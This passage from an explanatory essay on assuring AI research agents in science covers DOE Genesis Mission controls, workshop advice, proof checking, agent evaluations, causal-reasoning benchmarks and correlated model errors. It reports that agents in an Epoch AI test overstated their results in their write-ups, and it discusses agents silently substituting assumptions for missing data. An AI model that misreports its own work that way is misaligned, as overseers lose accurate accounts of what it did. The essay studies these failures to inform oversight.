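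The call for projects, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), is more demanding. As first issued in March, it offered small teams $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and then let them compete for larger awards. Each team had to propose measures for deciding whether its work should continue. The department encouraged measures of "AI advantage", such as performance that keeps improving as a team adds data or computing power. Reviewers judge whether every project's methods are robust, but they consider rigorous testing and validation under realistic conditions only for applied technology. A basic-science team could therefore show that its model improves with more data without showing that the model is accurate enough for any particular decision.

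The same document describes commercial coding assistants as not yet trustworthy enough for robust scientific software. It invites research on numerical guarantees, on tracing the origin of results and on detecting attacks meant to produce false scientific conclusions. So the department is funding some of the missing methods while other projects are already building on the models.

### Earning autonomy

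People who build and use the agents have given more specific advice. Slides from the Genesis Mission (2026) present the recommendations of a working meeting, which proposed that agents be granted autonomy based on evidence of their reliability. The meeting also set minimum controls for four levels of use.

| Use | Minimum controls |
|---|---|
| Exploration, such as literature searches and coding help | A log of actions, a spending limit and a list of permitted tools |
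| Supervised work with several steps | Human review of the plan, checkpoints, and approval for costly steps |
| Validated routine work | Fixed software versions, regression tests and signed outputs |
| Work that affects a facility or safety | A deterministic protocol, minimal access rights, independent monitoring and a kill switch |

The controls in the bottom row resemble the furnace's guard, because they limit an agent's actions even if nobody understands the agent. The routine work in the row above has a fixed task, so the older methods apply there too. A laboratory can validate one version of an agent for sorting one kind of image, and repeat the tests when the version changes, even though it can't validate a language model for everything.

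Participants at the meeting also wanted every serious run to leave a record of the plan, data, tools, errors, retries and human corrections, so that evaluators could judge the process as well as the answer. An agent that replaces missing data with an assumption without reporting it may still get the right answer, but it is not safe to use again.

*Agentic AI for User Facilities* (Hellert, Abramov and colleagues, 2026) reports similar conclusions from a January 2026 workshop of about 100 participants from US and allied research facilities. The consensus was that agents should recommend consequential steps and people should approve them. By default, an agent would be able to read data but not change settings. The participants still regarded validation and verification as "fundamental challenges", and warned that language models may confidently cite papers that do not exist.

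The report identifies the loss of human skill as the most critical structural risk. If agents tune an accelerator for years, its operators may lose the ability to tune it themselves when an agent fails, or to recognise a bad recommendation. The report recommends training operators and holding regular drills without the agent. Human approval also becomes a weak safeguard when nearly every recommendation is right, because reviewers tend to miss rare errors, just as people searching images tend to miss rare targets.

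Some tasks now need little manual work. In a demonstration that the Department of Energy (2026) describes, an AI coding agent moved files to a supercomputer, trained a model there to recognise handwritten digits, and reported the result, all in under two minutes. The digit model was 99.3% accurate, but that figure does not measure the agent's reliability. At 95% confidence, one successful run rules out only agent failure rates above 95%.

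### Proofs, analyses and claims about nature

Checking an agent's output is often easier than assuring the agent itself. How much a check can establish depends on the kind of output.

A mathematical proof written for a proof checker is the easiest output to assure. The checker, a small program, tests every step, so it makes no difference whether the proof came from a professor or an unreliable agent. People still need to read the statement of the theorem to check that it is the one they meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If someone enters it for "natural numbers" in a system whose natural numbers include zero, an agent can disprove it with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The checker will correctly accept this disproof, even though it doesn't disprove Fermat's theorem.

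If an agent has saved its code and data, others can rerun its analysis and catch invented numbers and some programming mistakes. A rerun does not show that the analysis was the right one. Anyone who reruns the comparison of high-energy and low-energy laser shots without accounting for capsule quality will get the same difference of 34 percentage points. Rerunning a reported analysis also doesn't reveal how many others were tried. If 100 agents each test a different pattern in random noise at the usual 5% threshold, about five will report a discovery, and a reader who sees only those five reports can reproduce all of them. This is one reason for the run record to include the failures.

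Agents can do much of this rerunning themselves. In a talk published by OpenAI, a researcher described agents that download papers, find or write the code, run it and score how closely the results match the published ones. The agents did much better when the original authors had shared their code and data.

Claims about nature need an experiment or a new observation. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents using its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Other scientists can rerun the search and confirm that the sequences are there. But CNN reported in October, in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that nobody yet knew what the system does. Resemblance to a known enzyme suggests a function, but biologists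 have to make the enzyme and test it to find out what it does.

Laboratory tests cannot show whether the finding was original. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, though he did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. Records of an agent's training data and inputs would help settle such disputes.

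The results of an experiment can also be misinterpreted, and automating the experiment does not remove the need to check the interpretation. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials, which they described as new, in 17 days. Software interpreted the X-ray measurements. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The robots had made real samples, but about two-thirds of the materials were probably known compounds whose atoms are less neatly ordered than the software had assumed.

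### How well research agents do

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two AI agents to invent a better way of training AI and compared their methods with a recent human one that the agents had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated these results. For assurance, the overstatement matters more than the low scores, because a modest result does little harm if the report describes it accurately.

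Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results don't reliably show whether they could have invented it. Tests of this kind stop being reliable once the discovery enters the training data, so evaluators need a supply of unpublished discoveries.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that an agent can complete every practical step of a study without reaching a conclusion that experts accept.

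Both evaluations concern research on AI, where an experiment is usually a computer program. An older but more detailed test covers the natural sciences. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) developed Kosmos, an agent that reads papers and analyses datasets for up to 12 hours, and had scientists check 102 statements from its reports, in fields such as biology and materials science.

| Kind of statement | Checked | Judged accurate |
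|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 47 (85%) |
| Claim from the literature | 28 | 23 (82%) |
| Interpretation that combines several findings | 19 | 11 (58%) |

The agent was least reliable at interpretation, which is also the hardest kind of statement to check. The sample included only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. Overall, 79% of the statements were accurate. At that rate, if errors were independent, a report with ten statements would have a 10% chance of being entirely correct. Kosmos is a year old, and newer agents may well do better, but an average accuracy that sounds high may not be enough for a long chain of reasoning.

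### Do language models reason about causes?

An agent that plans experiments needs to predict what interventions will do. Language models can write fluently about causes, but Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Causal Parrots* that the models may simply repeat the many causal statements in their training text, such as that smoking causes cancer.

Early test results could be explained by either recall or reasoning. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) gave models the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one affects the other. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time, better than methods that analyse the data, but it could also recite part of the benchmark.

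A language model's recall is useful even if it is not reasoning, because it can supply background knowledge for a causal graph. The model could list the likely confounders in a furnace log faster than an engineer. It is less likely to be right about a new detector or an unfamiliar kind of plasma, because nobody has yet written down the causes.

Evaluators can test a model's causal reasoning by supplying the causal graph and the probabilities and asking for a calculation. *CLadder* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this, with invented words in some questions so that a model cannot rely on familiar facts. GPT-4 answered 62% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Instructing it to work through the problem in formal steps raised its accuracy to 70%.

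Later models still had difficulty with counterfactuals. These require an extra inference from what actually happened. In the laser example, the failure is evidence about that particular shot. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Executable Counterfactuals* that many earlier tests let models skip this inference. They wrote problems that require it, and models including o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were 25 to 40% less accurate on these than on questions about interventions.

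These scores should not be taken to represent the models available in late 2026. A current agent can write a program to do the calculation, so exercises that supply a complete graph are probably a weak test of its limits. A better test would give the agent the laser log without capsule quality, under invented variable names, and ask how much high energy helps. The correct answer is that the log can't settle the question. A good agent would ask how the operators chose the energy, or propose setting it at random for some shots. An agent that confidently answered "34 points" would be a dangerous adviser, even though its arithmetic was correct. Evaluators should also include logs from randomised experiments, where 34 points would be the right answer, so that an agent can't pass by always refusing to give a number.

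### A thousand checks by the same model

Supporters of agents can point out that people leave many checks undone, including some that Jakeman and colleagues recommend. Agents could do these checks for every project. They could also look for leakage in thousands of papers, which no journal has enough reviewers to do.

The objection is that an agent's checker may share its blind spots. Suppose a model acting as a checker finds 90% of ordinary errors, and that 5% of all errors are of a kind that no copy of it can recognise. After k checks, the share of errors that remain is

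0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ᵏ

which is 14.5% after one check, 6% after two and 5% after a thousand. If an expert then finds 60% of whatever is left after two checks, the share falls to 2.4%. One person with different blind spots is worth more here than 998 further checks by the model.

Using models from several companies may help less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, random mistakes would agree a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

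Checks are most valuable when their results do not depend on a language model's judgement, as with proof checking, reruns on fresh data and measurements. Agents do not need to be trustworthy to prepare these checks in large numbers. Experts can also audit a random sample of an agent's outputs. If they find no errors in 300 outputs, the error rate is probably below 1%, provided they can recognise errors and future tasks resemble the sampled ones.

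### Why there will be more experiments

The Academies' committee expects that AI for science "will demand more and different physical experiments" to test its predictions. Its main reason is that a model may do well in general but fail under particular conditions that nobody has tested, and simulations can't rule this out because they may be wrong under those conditions too. The SCAC Genesis Mission Subcommittee (2026), which advises the department, is more optimistic about speed but agrees that AI will not eliminate the need for experiments.

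AI may well reduce the number of experiments per discovery, but the total number could still rise. Suppose chemists used to test 100 materials to find one that worked, and a model's suggestions work one time in ten, so they now need ten tests per success. If the model suggests 1,000 materials where the chemists used to have 100 ideas, they have ten times as many tests to run and can expect 100 successes instead of one.

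Accuracy is even more important in screening. In a project that the committee cites as a success, Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used AI and large-scale computing to reduce about 32 million candidate battery materials to 18. If a screen wrongly passed 1% of 32 million unsuitable materials, 320,000 would remain. The chemists still had to make a material and test it in a battery to see whether it worked.

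Some of the additional experiments would need to test randomly chosen candidates that the model rejected. A laboratory that tests only the materials a model recommends will never learn which good ones the model missed, just as seizure records omit the sources that got past the border. Other experiments would need to be repeated to measure natural variation, as the fusion team did by accident when it tried and failed to reproduce its record shot. Both kinds of experiment are less likely to produce a breakthrough, so a programme that judges its projects by discoveries has little incentive to pay for them.

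Funding for experiments is already disputed. According to Zhang, Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. Computing can expand much faster than most experimental facilities. An agent could propose a thousand capsule designs in a day, but the National Ignition Facility would need a century to test them all at ten full-scale fuel shots a year.
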